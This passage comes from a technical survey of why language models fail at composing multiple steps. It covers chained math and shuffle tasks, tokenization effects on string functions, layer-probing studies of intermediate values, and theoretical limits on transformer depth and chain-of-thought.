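The shortfall depends heavily on the problems. Qwen3-235B came within three points of the estimate on the 2024 problems but fell 38 points short on the 2025 ones, although it did about equally well on both sets when given one problem at a time. Memorization may explain some of this. Models sometimes solved the last problem after getting an earlier one wrong, which should be nearly impossible if they used the wrong answer. *R-HORIZON* suggests that some of the problems were in the training data. A model that remembers a solution doesn't need the earlier answers, and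 it has had more opportunity to see older problems.

R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH500 falls faster with chain length than a constant error rate predicts. It solved 93.6% of single problems, but its 11.8% on chains of eight corresponds to about 77% per problem, which is a substantial drop. At 77% per problem, it would solve about 1.4% of chains of sixteen. It solved none, though that difference is small.

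Wrong answers carried over from earlier problems can't explain the shortfall, because a chain counts as right only if every answer in it is right. Most of the added errors were mistakes in solving the problems themselves, and far fewer were in the linking formulas. R1-Qwen-7B also scored below the product when the problems were independent, which shows that a longer task lowers accuracy even if no value passes from one part to the next. Its accuracy was lower still on linked problems. Each link replaces a number in the problem with a variable, which adds a calculation and may also make the problem harder to read.

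Models also used more reasoning tokens on early problems than on later ones, even when the later ones were harder. DeepSeek-R1 and a 32-billion-parameter model did better when the hard problems came first, which suggests that this uneven use of tokens reduced their accuracy somewhat. The position of the errors levelled off at around 4,000 to 6,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8,000 to 10,000 for the 32-billion one. This fits an error rate that rises with length, but a model that uses too few tokens on later problems would produce much the same pattern.

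### Newer reasoning models

Written reasoning lets models complete much longer chains. Sinha and colleagues also gave models many dictionary words in a single turn and looked for the longest list whose values they could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled at most six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, and GPT-5 reached 2,176, which corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per addition. This test is more forgiving than a list of shuffles, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups.

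Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested newer models on a task much closer to Rahmani's. Five people start in five rooms, two of them swap rooms in each line, and the model has to output each person's final room. Lee used five documents at each length, and ten models answered the 1,000-swap documents by reasoning alone.

| Model | Documents solved, of 5 (1,000 swaps) |
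|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 |

With only five documents, the true success rate could be as low as 55%, but even that would require about 99.94% accuracy per swap. The zero scores have different causes. Nemotron-3-Ultra ran out of tokens before answering on all five documents, and Qwen3.5-397B repeated the starting rooms. In one document, everyone ends up back where they started, so a model that ignored every swap would get it right.

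Lee also split the documents into blocks of 50 lines, asked the models to list the pair in each line, and had a program apply the swaps in order. All seven models tested this way at every length identified every swap correctly and so solved all five 1,000-swap documents, even though four of them had solved none of these documents alone. Their failures therefore came from applying the swaps or from working through the whole document at once. CWM, by contrast, failed mainly at copying the commands, but Lee's models never had to copy more than 50 lines at a time.

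*LEAD* (2026) found that isolating the individual steps of long puzzles helped models more than shortening the text they had to work from. This agrees with Lee's result and makes it less likely that text length alone caused the failures.

Lee also tested a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on shuffles of five items at several lengths. Without visible reasoning, it solved 3 of 100 sequences of two shuffles. With reasoning, it solved 96 of 100 at that length and all the sequences of 8, 16 and 32 shuffles. It tracked every step correctly in 23 of 25 sequences of 64 shuffles, 6 of 8 sequences of 128, and 1 of 4 sequences of 256.

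These samples are small, but they suggest that the error rate rises with length. Among sequences of 8 or more shuffles, all seven failures came in those of 64 or more, which account for only about half of the shuffles tested. If the error rate were constant, that would happen about 1% of the time. The four failures on sequences of two shuffles don't fit the pattern and must have a cause other than length.

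Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 240 tokens per shuffle on sequences of 8 to 32 shuffles. At that rate, it would have reached the 16,384-token limit that Rahmani set for GPT-5 after 68 steps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote about 28 tokens per swap, so a more concise model could have finished all 128 steps within the limit. Depending on how much GPT-5 reasoned, the limit may have contributed to its decline on long programs, along with mistakes in tracking the values.

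Token limits don't explain all the failures of newer models. On StateBench, a 2026 benchmark of variable updates buried in long documents, Lee gave models up to 16,384 output tokens. In one category, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 17 of 30 items and ran out of tokens on the other 13, so its score there reflects the token limit. GPT-6 Sol finished 28 of the 30 but got only one right. With four times as many tokens and a higher reasoning setting, it solved 4 of 30. When it listed the updates and a program applied them, all 30 answers were correct.

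## Token boundaries and intermediate results inside the model

Models often process long lists of updates for dozens of steps before making a mistake, but CWM already fails at two or three steps on chains of string functions. One possible explanation is that its tokens hide the individual characters that a string function needs. Another is that the model has to compute intermediate results without writing them down.

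### How a separator can disappear

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. The tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large body of text. To split a new string, it starts with the smallest units and applies the same merges in the order it learned them. An early merge can therefore join a character to one neighbour and prevent a later merge with the other.

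Rahmani gives an example from a program that CWM got wrong. The program splits "a-.-.b" wherever "-." occurs. On its own, "-." is a single token, but in the longer string the tokenizer merges the two middle characters, which gives "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b". The token for "-." is therefore missing, even though the text contains the separator twice. Python returns "a", an empty string and "b", but CWM returned "a", "-" and "b".

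A model that searched only for the separator's token would find nothing to split. CWM did split the string but left a stray hyphen, which suggests that it had partial information about the characters. Rahmani's second example also fits a literal token search poorly. CWM had to find the last occurrence of " B " in " BaB ". There is none, so Python returns −1, but CWM answered 1. The token for a space followed by B is missing from this text too, so a search for it would have given the right answer. Both errors fit a looser version of the explanation, in which the model has to recall how each token is spelled and does so unreliably.

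Most of the string functions can move token boundaries. A common word like "planet" is often a single token, but "pLaNeT", "plnt" and "p-l-a-n-e-t" usually split into several smaller ones. The effect is clearest with numbers. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Llama 3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Adding a 1 at the front changes every token, giving 184, 920, 799 and 13. In a chain of string functions, the model may have to write each result in tokens very different from those it has just read.

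Chains of single letters avoid the problem, because the model only has to learn 26 pairs of tokens for "next letter". Small numbers in a list also tend to keep their own tokens when their neighbours change. CWM's perfect scores on these chains therefore fit the token explanation, but the short values would also explain them.

Inserting hyphens into a string breaks up tokens that cover several letters, but it also nearly doubles the string's length. Removing vowels or shifting letters afterwards should therefore become easier if the main problem is that tokens hide spelling, and harder if the main problem is length. This test could separate the two explanations, but Rahmani's scores by depth can't show which happens.

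Rahmani's evidence for the token explanation is a correlation. Failures were concentrated in strings, where token boundaries move most. Rahmani didn't run the same chains on a model that reads individual characters.

### The same text in different tokens

Zheng and colleagues changed the tokens without changing the text or retraining the model. A word that is normally one token can also be given to the model as single letters, because the vocabulary includes those too. For arithmetic, they grouped digits in threes from the right, so that the groups matched thousands and millions. The table shows how these changes affected the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

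| Task | Usual tokens | Alternative tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words whose initials form an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the correct description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |
| Manipulate characters and words (the CUTE benchmark) | 68.0% | 52.7% |

Moving the token boundaries nearly doubled accuracy on arithmetic, which is good evidence that their position matters. But single-letter tokens made the model worse at CUTE, the benchmark closest to Rahmani's string functions. The other two models tested, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, also lost accuracy on CUTE.

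One likely reason is that the models had never trained on text split this way, which lowered their scores on almost all of the 20 benchmarks. Llama kept about 78% of its CUTE score, close to its 79% average across benchmarks. OLMo 2 kept 90%, compared with an average of 62%, so easier access to the letters may have offset some of the loss in that model.

Models can often recover from unusual token boundaries. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models given single-character tokens rebuild whole words internally, with the help of their early layers, and use these words in later reasoning. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo 2 the same programming problems split into tokens in different ways. During training, the differences between the model's internal states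 for these versions shrank in every layer they plotted except the last, but didn't disappear. The model could solve some problems with a different split that it failed with the usual one.

Moving a token boundary doesn't usually stop a model from understanding a text. But a string function depends on spelling rather than meaning, and a random string like "qgjucy" contains no word for the model to reconstruct.

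*Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) provides stronger evidence by training models from scratch. One of its 24-layer models takes subword tokens as input and another takes bytes, which in plain English text are single characters. Both were first trained on the same 4 billion words of ordinary text. After further training on 500 examples of each CUTE task, the byte model scored 97.5% and the subword model 46.4%. When those examples made up only 1% of the further training data, the scores were 55.8% and 33.1%.

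Some of Edman and Fraser's models took bytes as input but did most of their processing on whole words, which is faster. A 12-layer model with ten word-level layers scored 0% after training on the CUTE examples alone. It scored 64% when attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, worked on bytes in those ten layers, and 1.4% when only the other main component of each layer did. Character tasks therefore seem to require moving information between individual characters, in addition to reading bytes as input.

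*Bolmo* (2025) converted existing subword models to bytes with a small amount of extra training. Edman and Fraser report a CUTE score of 78.6% for the converted model, compared with 72.9% for the subword version. The extra training included CUTE examples, so the switch to bytes may not account for all of that gain. Edman and Fraser also point to Amharic as a natural experiment. Ordinary subword models score close to 100% on character tasks in Amharic, although they have seen very little Amharic text. Their tokenizers typically have no merges for the Amharic script, so the models read it as bytes.

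All these experiments test single operations. Rahmani's chains used only functions that CWM handled well alone, so token boundaries can explain the gap only if they cause more trouble inside a chain than at its start. This is plausible because chains produce strings that mix cases, hyphens and digits, while the atomic test used simpler strings. But removing token boundaries doesn't guarantee success on chains. Shin and colleagues' character-level model, trained on at most two functions together, solved no five-function test chains unaided.

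A better test would split every intermediate string into single letters as soon as CWM writes it, or convert CWM to read and write bytes and run the same chains again. Splitting only the starting string wouldn't be enough. Zheng and colleagues found that models given unusual tokens still write their output in the usual ones, so CWM would probably write the second string in the trace in its usual tokens.

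### Rewriting programs to show more values

A line of Python can compute several values, and a trace may record only the last one. For example, one line might count how often a number occurs in a list, pair the count with the number, and add the pair to another list. To test whether such unrecorded values caused CWM's errors, Rahmani automatically rewrote the programs it had gotten wrong. The new version of this line stores the count in one variable and the pair in another, so both appear in the trace.

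A second kind of rewriting replaced some string operations with loops. To find the position of a letter, for example, the new code compares the characters one by one and stops at the first match. Rahmani ran the original and rewritten programs to check that they gave the same output.

The table shows the results for the string chains, with 100 chains at each depth.

| Depth | Failed at first | Recovered | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
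|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 3 | 75% | 78% |
| 3 | 42 | 5 | 58% | 63% |
| 4 | 61 | 4 | 39% | 43% |
| 5 | 75 | 3 | 25% | 28% |

Rewriting recovered 15 of the 203 failed chains (7%). It recovered a much larger share of failures on the short programs of CruxEval-O, about 43 of 120 (36%), which raised accuracy from 85.0% to 90.4%.

The small gain on chains suggests that CWM's main problem wasn't a lack of written results between functions. The original traces already showed each result twice, so giving the string its own name adds a third copy but no new information. Rewriting can also reveal intermediate results inside a function, such as the pieces "anet" and "pl" that one rotation function joins to make "anetpl". Programs in CruxEval-O probably contain more such hidden steps, which would explain the larger gain there.

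The test gives little evidence about whether CWM would do better if it worked through each string one character at a time. The loops replaced only searches, counts and replacements of a single character. Just two of the 15 string functions contain a similar operation. One checks whether a letter is a vowel, and the other would replace "a" with "3", but only in a branch that never runs. The loops wouldn't help with "a-.-.b" either, because its separator has two characters.

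Rahmani also rewrote only the programs that CWM had failed, so accuracy could only rise. If rewriting would have made CWM fail three of the 75 chains it had solved at depth two, the real gain would be zero. Any change to a program might also turn a borderline failure into a success. A fair comparison would run both versions of every chain, and a third version with a harmless change that reveals no new values.

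Longer traces may have hidden part of the benefit of rewriting, because each extra copy of a string is another chance for a mistake and the added loops can push a trace past the token limit. On HumanEval, where almost half of the failures were unfinished traces, rewriting raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, equivalent to about four of the 62 failures.

### Reading intermediate values from the layers

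When a model answers without writing out intermediate steps, its output doesn't show whether it computed f(x) before g(f(x)), so researchers have to look for the intermediate value inside the model.

A model represents each position in the text as a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer. If a model computes the Spanish opposite of "bogus", for example, the lens might rank "authentic" first in a middle layer and "auténtico" first near the end.

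Khandelwal and Pavlick used this method on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, with questions whose individual steps the model could answer. They measured how clearly a value appeared by the reciprocal rank of its token, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth.

When Llama translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the lens showed the opposite before the translation. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, such as 1942 for *Cape Fear*, directed by Martin Scorsese, the lens showed no director before the year appeared. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first pattern compositional processing and the second direct processing.

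On average, an intermediate value was visible in only one of two very similar arithmetic tasks. In one task, Llama had to add 10 to a number and double the result, so 699 becomes 709 and then 1418. It could also double 699 first, to get 1398, and then add 20. The second task used 100 instead of 10, and its individual questions ranged from no visible intermediate value to a clear one. Across all tasks, though, most questions were near one extreme or the other, with the best reciprocal rank of an intermediate value either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of cases.

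The difference between tasks is related to how the model arranges words and numbers in its vector space. For some tasks, adding roughly the same vector to each input gives the right answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated this vector from 100 examples per task and tested it on the rest. The better the vector worked on a task, the weaker the signs of an intermediate value (r² = 0.65). If adding one vector turns films into their directors' birth years, the model may find the year without first identifying the director.

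The correlation was similar in four other models, with an r² between 0.61 and 0.75. But the Llama result is based on only 12 tasks, and it fell to 0.30 when Khandelwal and Pavlick used a different method of reading the layers, so the link may be weaker than the main result suggests.

Accuracy on a task was only weakly related to whether intermediate values appeared inside the model (r² = 0.22), so models can do well with or without them. On many of the questions Llama got wrong, it had still computed the intermediate value. Intermediate values seemed less common in failures than in successes when all tasks were pooled, but Khandelwal and Pavlick think this is mostly because the failures came from a different mix of tasks.

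The logit lens can miss values that the model stores in a form unlike its output vocabulary, and it can show values that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses a value, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied an intermediate vector from one question into another. Suppose the model is asked for the Spanish opposite of "bogus" and receives a vector from a question about the German opposite of "excessive". If it uses that vector, its answer should shift towards the Spanish for "insufficient". On average, such swaps sharply weakened the original answer and, to a lesser extent, strengthened the answer that matched the new vector. The effect was smaller in two tasks about companies. In the arithmetic tasks, the copied vector seemed to carry a finished answer rather than an intermediate value.

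These results don't cover string functions well. The only spelling task was to drop a word's last letter and reverse the rest, and Llama solved too few of those questions for the task to be included in the correlations.

### When the second step comes too late

A model may compute the intermediate value and still fail because it has too few suitable layers left for the second step. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed this explanation after studying six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one of their prompts, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono.

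A method called Patchscopes inserts a vector from one prompt into another that asks the model to describe it. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the vector contained information about him. When the 40-layer Llama 2 model answered correctly, the first step tended to come before the second. On average, the intermediate person first became readable around layer 8 and the final answer around layer 17.

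If the intermediate value appears too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the second step. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and continues from there, so that the model can use its earlier layers again. On questions that a model had failed even though it could recall both facts, back-patching produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and the position of the vector.

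Those figures are upper limits on what back-patching could achieve in practice. Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of an earlier and a later layer led to the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Some changes may also have produced the right answer by chance, and the main results include no comparison with random changes to the vectors.

The direct evidence that the intermediate value appears later in failures is weaker. In Llama 3 8B, the value first appeared around layer 9 in correct answers and layer 12 in failures. The differences in the other models were smaller, and in two of the six models the value appeared slightly earlier in failures. Late first steps may explain some failures, but they can't be the only cause.

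Later work focuses more on which layers store the second fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-step questions used only 95% of them. After enough training, the model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact came from that 95%, even when the first did not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model failed, although it had found the correct intermediate value.

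Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the model learns single facts. Its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into output, so the upper layers don't learn to look up the fact. In a two-step question, the intermediate value isn't ready until around layer 5, so the upper layers have to do the second lookup. They can do this only for facts that were used as a second step in training.

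Reusing the lower layers largely fixed the problem. Zhang and colleagues built a version that runs the same four layers twice, so the second step can use the facts learned for the first. Accuracy on questions with an unpractised second fact rose from near chance to 97%, or 84% if the first fact was unpractised too. With facts in ordinary language, accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively. This supports the idea behind back-patching, since both methods return the intermediate value to layers that can look up the next fact.

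The intermediate value also has to be in a form that those layers can use. In Zhang and colleagues' standard model, the vector for an intermediate value had almost no similarity to the vector for the same item as an input (−0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1). In the version with repeated layers, the similarity was 0.81. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found a related mismatch and reduced it by training models to repeat an item unchanged, which helped them use an intermediate value as the input to a second step.

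The order of steps also becomes less clear in longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. In two-step questions, the intermediate value became readable before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. But in four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first became readable around layer 4, on average, and the first intermediate value around layer 6. The older GPT-J model didn't show this reversal in its four-step averages.

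Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls likely answers from the wording of the question while it is still working out the earlier steps. An early sign of the answer may therefore be a guess that later layers confirm or reject. This is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence in which each step starts only after the previous one finishes, although a model could combine early guesses with step-by-step processing.

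Models outside these studies also fail to use intermediate values. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes Llama 2 models that reliably recalled the intermediate fact but often failed to apply the second step to it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt listed three people's birth years and which other people were born in the same years, and the model had to give the birth year of one of those others. No model reliably beat a random guess among the three years.

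That test included models that aren't transformers, so the difficulty isn't specific to transformers. Newer models can perform many more steps before writing anything, as GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on lookups of up to ten steps shows.

CWM, by contrast, writes down the result of each function and reads it as ordinary text, starting at its first layer, when it begins the next function. Even if it computes one result in a late layer, it can therefore still use all its layers for the next function.

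A single function may still involve hidden steps. To alternate the case of a token that covers several letters, CWM has to recall the spelling, change the right letters and find tokens that spell the result. If it writes the new string directly, it has to do much of this before the first new token. Single letters and booleans require far less hidden work. Token boundaries and hidden intermediate values could therefore be parts of the same problem, but Rahmani didn't examine CWM's layers. Back-patching at the first wrong token of a failed string chain could test this, especially if repeated on a version of CWM that reads characters.

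## What theory says about composition in transformers

Back-patching and repeated layers both let a model perform more operations in sequence. An ordinary transformer runs a fixed number of layers before it writes each token, so some chains should be too long for it to finish before it answers. Researchers have formalized this idea in theorems about what a transformer can compute without writing out steps and how much writing them out helps. The theorems cover every possible setting of the model's weights, so they show what a transformer could compute, which may be far more than it learns in training.

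### One pass through the layers

Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel. Information can move between positions within a layer, but a result computed at one position is available to the others only from the next layer on. A longer prompt therefore adds parallel work but no layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a total number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A threshold gate checks whether at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each number inside the model grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, and that the model's other components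 need similarly little memory.

TC⁰ circuits can count, sort and multiply long numbers. They probably can't solve systems of linear equations in general, though this depends on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than certain other classes. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

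This theorem concerns exact solutions for inputs of every length, so a large model may still solve every instance of a "hard" problem up to some size. The theorem also doesn't rule out solving short chains. If fixed-depth circuits can compute each of five functions, connecting those circuits in sequence makes another fixed-depth circuit. Such circuits can compute all of Rahmani's string functions, which require little more than comparing characters and counting positions. Some transformer could therefore answer five-function string chains directly, although it might need more layers than existing models have.

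### Two functions and one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove a limit that needs no unproven conjecture, but only for a single attention layer. The prompt lists the values of two functions as facts, such as "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor", and then asks for the profession of John's mother. Call the first function g and the second f, and suppose that each has n possible inputs. The layer has H attention heads, and each head passes on d numbers with p bits each. The layer can't answer every such question correctly if

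H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

The proof involves three imaginary people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows x and has to find f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can send g(x). Faye doesn't know g(x), so her message has to cover every possible input to f. There are nⁿ possible functions f, and it takes n log₂ n bits to tell them all apart. If Faye uses fewer bits, she has to send the same message for at least two different functions. These functions differ on some input, and if that input is g(x), Xavier can't know which answer is right.

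An attention layer that always gave the right answer would let the three solve their problem with a short message. Each head computes a weighted average over the tokens, which is one sum divided by another. The tokens that describe f add d numbers to the first sum and one number to the second, so Faye could send these contributions for all the heads in H(d + 1)p bits. Xavier could then work out the answer, which is impossible when the message has fewer than n log₂ n bits.

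In a typical model with 8 billion parameters, a layer has 32 heads that each pass on 128 16-bit numbers, which gives Faye about 66,000 bits. The limit applies only when each function has more than about 5,300 entries, so the prompt would have to contain over 10,000 facts. For random functions with 10,000 entries each, Peng and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least 17%. This lower bound never exceeds one third, however many entries the functions have.

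The argument fails with a second layer, because the first layer can find g(x) and the second can look it up in the list for f. The argument also depends on f being an arbitrary table. Peng and colleagues explain that for other kinds of functions, the limit depends on how much information it takes to identify f. Identifying one of Rahmani's 15 string functions takes less than four bits, plus a few more for details such as which prefix to add. A single attention head can pass on far more than that, so this argument sets no limit on the string chains.

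### Longer chains and more layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, again without unproven conjectures. In their task, a model with L layers has to apply L functions in a row, each given as a table. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order. Since tokens can draw only on earlier text, the tokens for the last function can't take the starting value into account. With a prompt of length n, the model fails if

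Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)).

A very small model with one more layer can solve the task. According to *Indexing* (2026), later work found a similar limit for a variant of the task, where a chain of k functions requires k layers. If every token can attend to the whole prompt, about log k layers are enough.

The limit of Chen and colleagues applies only to prompts far longer than any used in practice. For the layer size used above, the formula guarantees failure only once the prompt reaches about 10⁷⁷ tokens for a one-layer model, or about 10¹²³³ for a two-layer model. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) therefore uses the formula only as conceptual motivation for its experiments. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a comparable limit for state-space models, which process text with a running memory, but cautions that this limit applies to functions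 given as explicit tables, not to composition in general.

### What written steps add

When a model writes down an intermediate value, as in CWM's traces, it can start the next step at its first layer. Writing a hundred tokens therefore allows up to a hundred passes in sequence. A single-layer model that writes L steps can solve the task that Chen and colleagues proved too hard for a small model with L layers.

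*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the benefit of chain of thought grows with the number of steps.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with memory that grows as log n |
| About n | Any process that moves between a fixed number of states, such as repeated shuffles of five items |
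| A power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume idealized attention and a slight change to how the model normalizes its vectors. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with about T gates.

The extra tokens add sequential steps only if they carry intermediate results. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that a model whose written reasoning is replaced with filler can do no better than some fixed-depth circuit that answers at once. Filler does give the model more positions to compute in parallel, which can still help, as the meaningless count did in Greenblatt's tests.

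### Chains that reduce to a single step

A chain can need far fewer sequential steps than it has functions. The result of Rahmani's boolean chains, for example, depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The character functions each shift a letter by a fixed amount, so a chain of them amounts to a single shift. Moving "y" forward by one, forward by three, back by one and forward by five is the same as moving it forward by eight, which gives "g".

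The bitwise chains also simplify, because each function either moves the bits, flips some of them, or sets some to a constant. So however long the chain is, each bit of the result is either a constant or a single bit of the input, possibly flipped. The table traces the earlier chain that turned 5 into 2, with the letters a to e standing for the unknown bits of the input.

| After this function | Bit worth 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
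|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | e | d | c | b | a |
| Flip the lowest three bits | e | d | not c | not b | not a |
| Set the bit worth 8 | e | 1 | not c | not b | not a |
| Shift left | 1 | not c | not b | not a | 0 |
| Keep the lowest four bits | 0 | not c | not b | not a | 0 |
| Shift right | 0 | 0 | not c | not b | not a |

For non-negative numbers, the whole chain is equivalent to dividing the input by 8 and subtracting the remainder from 7. In a longer chain, a model could find each output bit without calculating the intermediate numbers. The shifts determine which input bit each output bit came from. If a function overwrites that bit with a constant, only the flips after the last overwrite matter.

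*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied such shortcuts in general. An automaton is a system with a fixed number of states, where each input symbol determines how the state changes. A switch that is either on or off is a simple example. A single transformer layer can find the switch's final position after T presses by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd.

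Every automaton has a shortcut if the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of T. A model can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 128 updates. For many automata, called solvable, a fixed number of layers is enough for any T, because counters and simple memory units can reproduce their behaviour.

Shuffles of three items form a solvable group, even though the result depends on their order. Each shuffle is a rotation, possibly combined with a reversal. A model can first count the reversals up to each point to find whether each rotation counts forwards or backwards, then add up the rotations with those signs. This takes two rounds of counting, however many shuffles there are.

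Shuffles of five items have no such breakdown. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer of fixed depth, limited precision and reasonable width can't track them over arbitrarily long sequences unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. Tracking five items is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so a fixed-depth shortcut for it would give one for every other problem in the class.

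Rahmani used this kind of shuffling to test CWM and GPT-5 on long programs. Seven rounds of pairing are enough to combine 128 shuffles, so a model with dozens of layers could in principle track them without writing out intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 updates. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton they tried, including one that tracks shuffles of five items.

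But the learned shortcuts were fragile. Models trained to track parity became less accurate when the sequence was longer or when switches were more or less common than in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to count the switches and then check whether the total was odd, and so failed on totals that were rare in training. A model that wrote out each state, and whose attention favoured recent tokens, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests.

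He and colleagues tested small transformers on composing sequences of 8 to 128 permutations, each drawn from the 60 even permutations of five items. Models that wrote the running result after each permutation solved sequences of every length. When the researchers erased that text before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, or one in 60. Models trained to answer immediately did well on short sequences but failed on longer ones, though models with more layers could handle longer sequences. Since the individual updates were no harder in the longer sequences, this compositionality gap was due to too little computation before answering.

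The same experiment gives weaker evidence on ordinary mathematics. Erasing the written reasoning of open models lowered their accuracy on competition and benchmark problems by 52 to 82 points, but no one knows how well a fixed-depth circuit could do on those problems. A model trained to reason first may also do badly without its reasoning even when one forward pass would be enough to solve the problem.

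### Errors that accumulate

A transformer that can represent every step correctly may still make occasional mistakes. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, analyse what happens when these add up. Suppose a model applies the same function n times. Given a correct value, it makes a mistake with probability ε. Given a wrong value, it arrives at the correct one anyway with probability at most c. If sₙ is the model's accuracy after n steps, then

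sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

The first term covers chains that were right and stayed right, and the second covers chains that recovered from a mistake. Applying this repeatedly gives

sₙ ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − ε − c/(c + ε)).

As the chain gets longer, this upper limit falls exponentially towards c/(c + ε). If the function has many possible outputs, a wrong value rarely leads back to the right one, so c/(c + ε) is close to zero. In boolean chains, a second mistake cancels the first, so c equals ε and c/(c + ε) is one half.

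Dziri and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks that combine many independent parts, such as the partial products in long multiplication. They argue that transformers may therefore be inherently limited on complex compositional tasks.

However, exponential decay alone is not a compositionality gap. If recovery is impossible, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is the product baseline for functions of equal accuracy. CWM's string chains show a gap because their accuracy fell far below that baseline.

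The derivation also leaves out most of the possible causes of a gap. It uses the same ε at every step, regardless of how long the value or the surrounding text has become. If mistakes become more common inside a chain, accuracy will fall below the limit, but the theorem does not explain why they would.

Recovery from mistakes may also be more common than Dziri and colleagues assume. Their theory treats an error-free chain as the main route to a correct answer, but in one of their tests on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps. They suggest that the models had memorized many products during training.

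### Short chains with every step written out

Limits on sequential computation are most relevant when a model has to answer a deep chain at once. If the chain needs more steps than the model's layers can perform, accuracy should fall below the product baseline. Kimi's falling accuracy per step on longer chains fits this pattern, but the theorems don't give the length at which a particular model should start to fail.

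These limits don't explain why CWM fails on chains of two to five string functions, because CWM writes down the result of each function. Peng and colleagues also note that their separate argument about multi-layer models applies only to tasks deeper than roughly the logarithm of the prompt's length. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that is about ten steps, ignoring constant factors.

A worst-case limit can't predict average accuracy either. If every fixed-depth circuit fails on at least one input in a million, the task is formally impossible for a transformer that answers at once, but the transformer could still be right 99.9999% of the time. He and colleagues separate tasks where a shallow circuit must fail on some input from tasks where it must fail on a substantial share of inputs. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, shallow circuits can do no better than guessing on long sequences of even permutations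 of five items. No comparable result exists for Rahmani's string chains.

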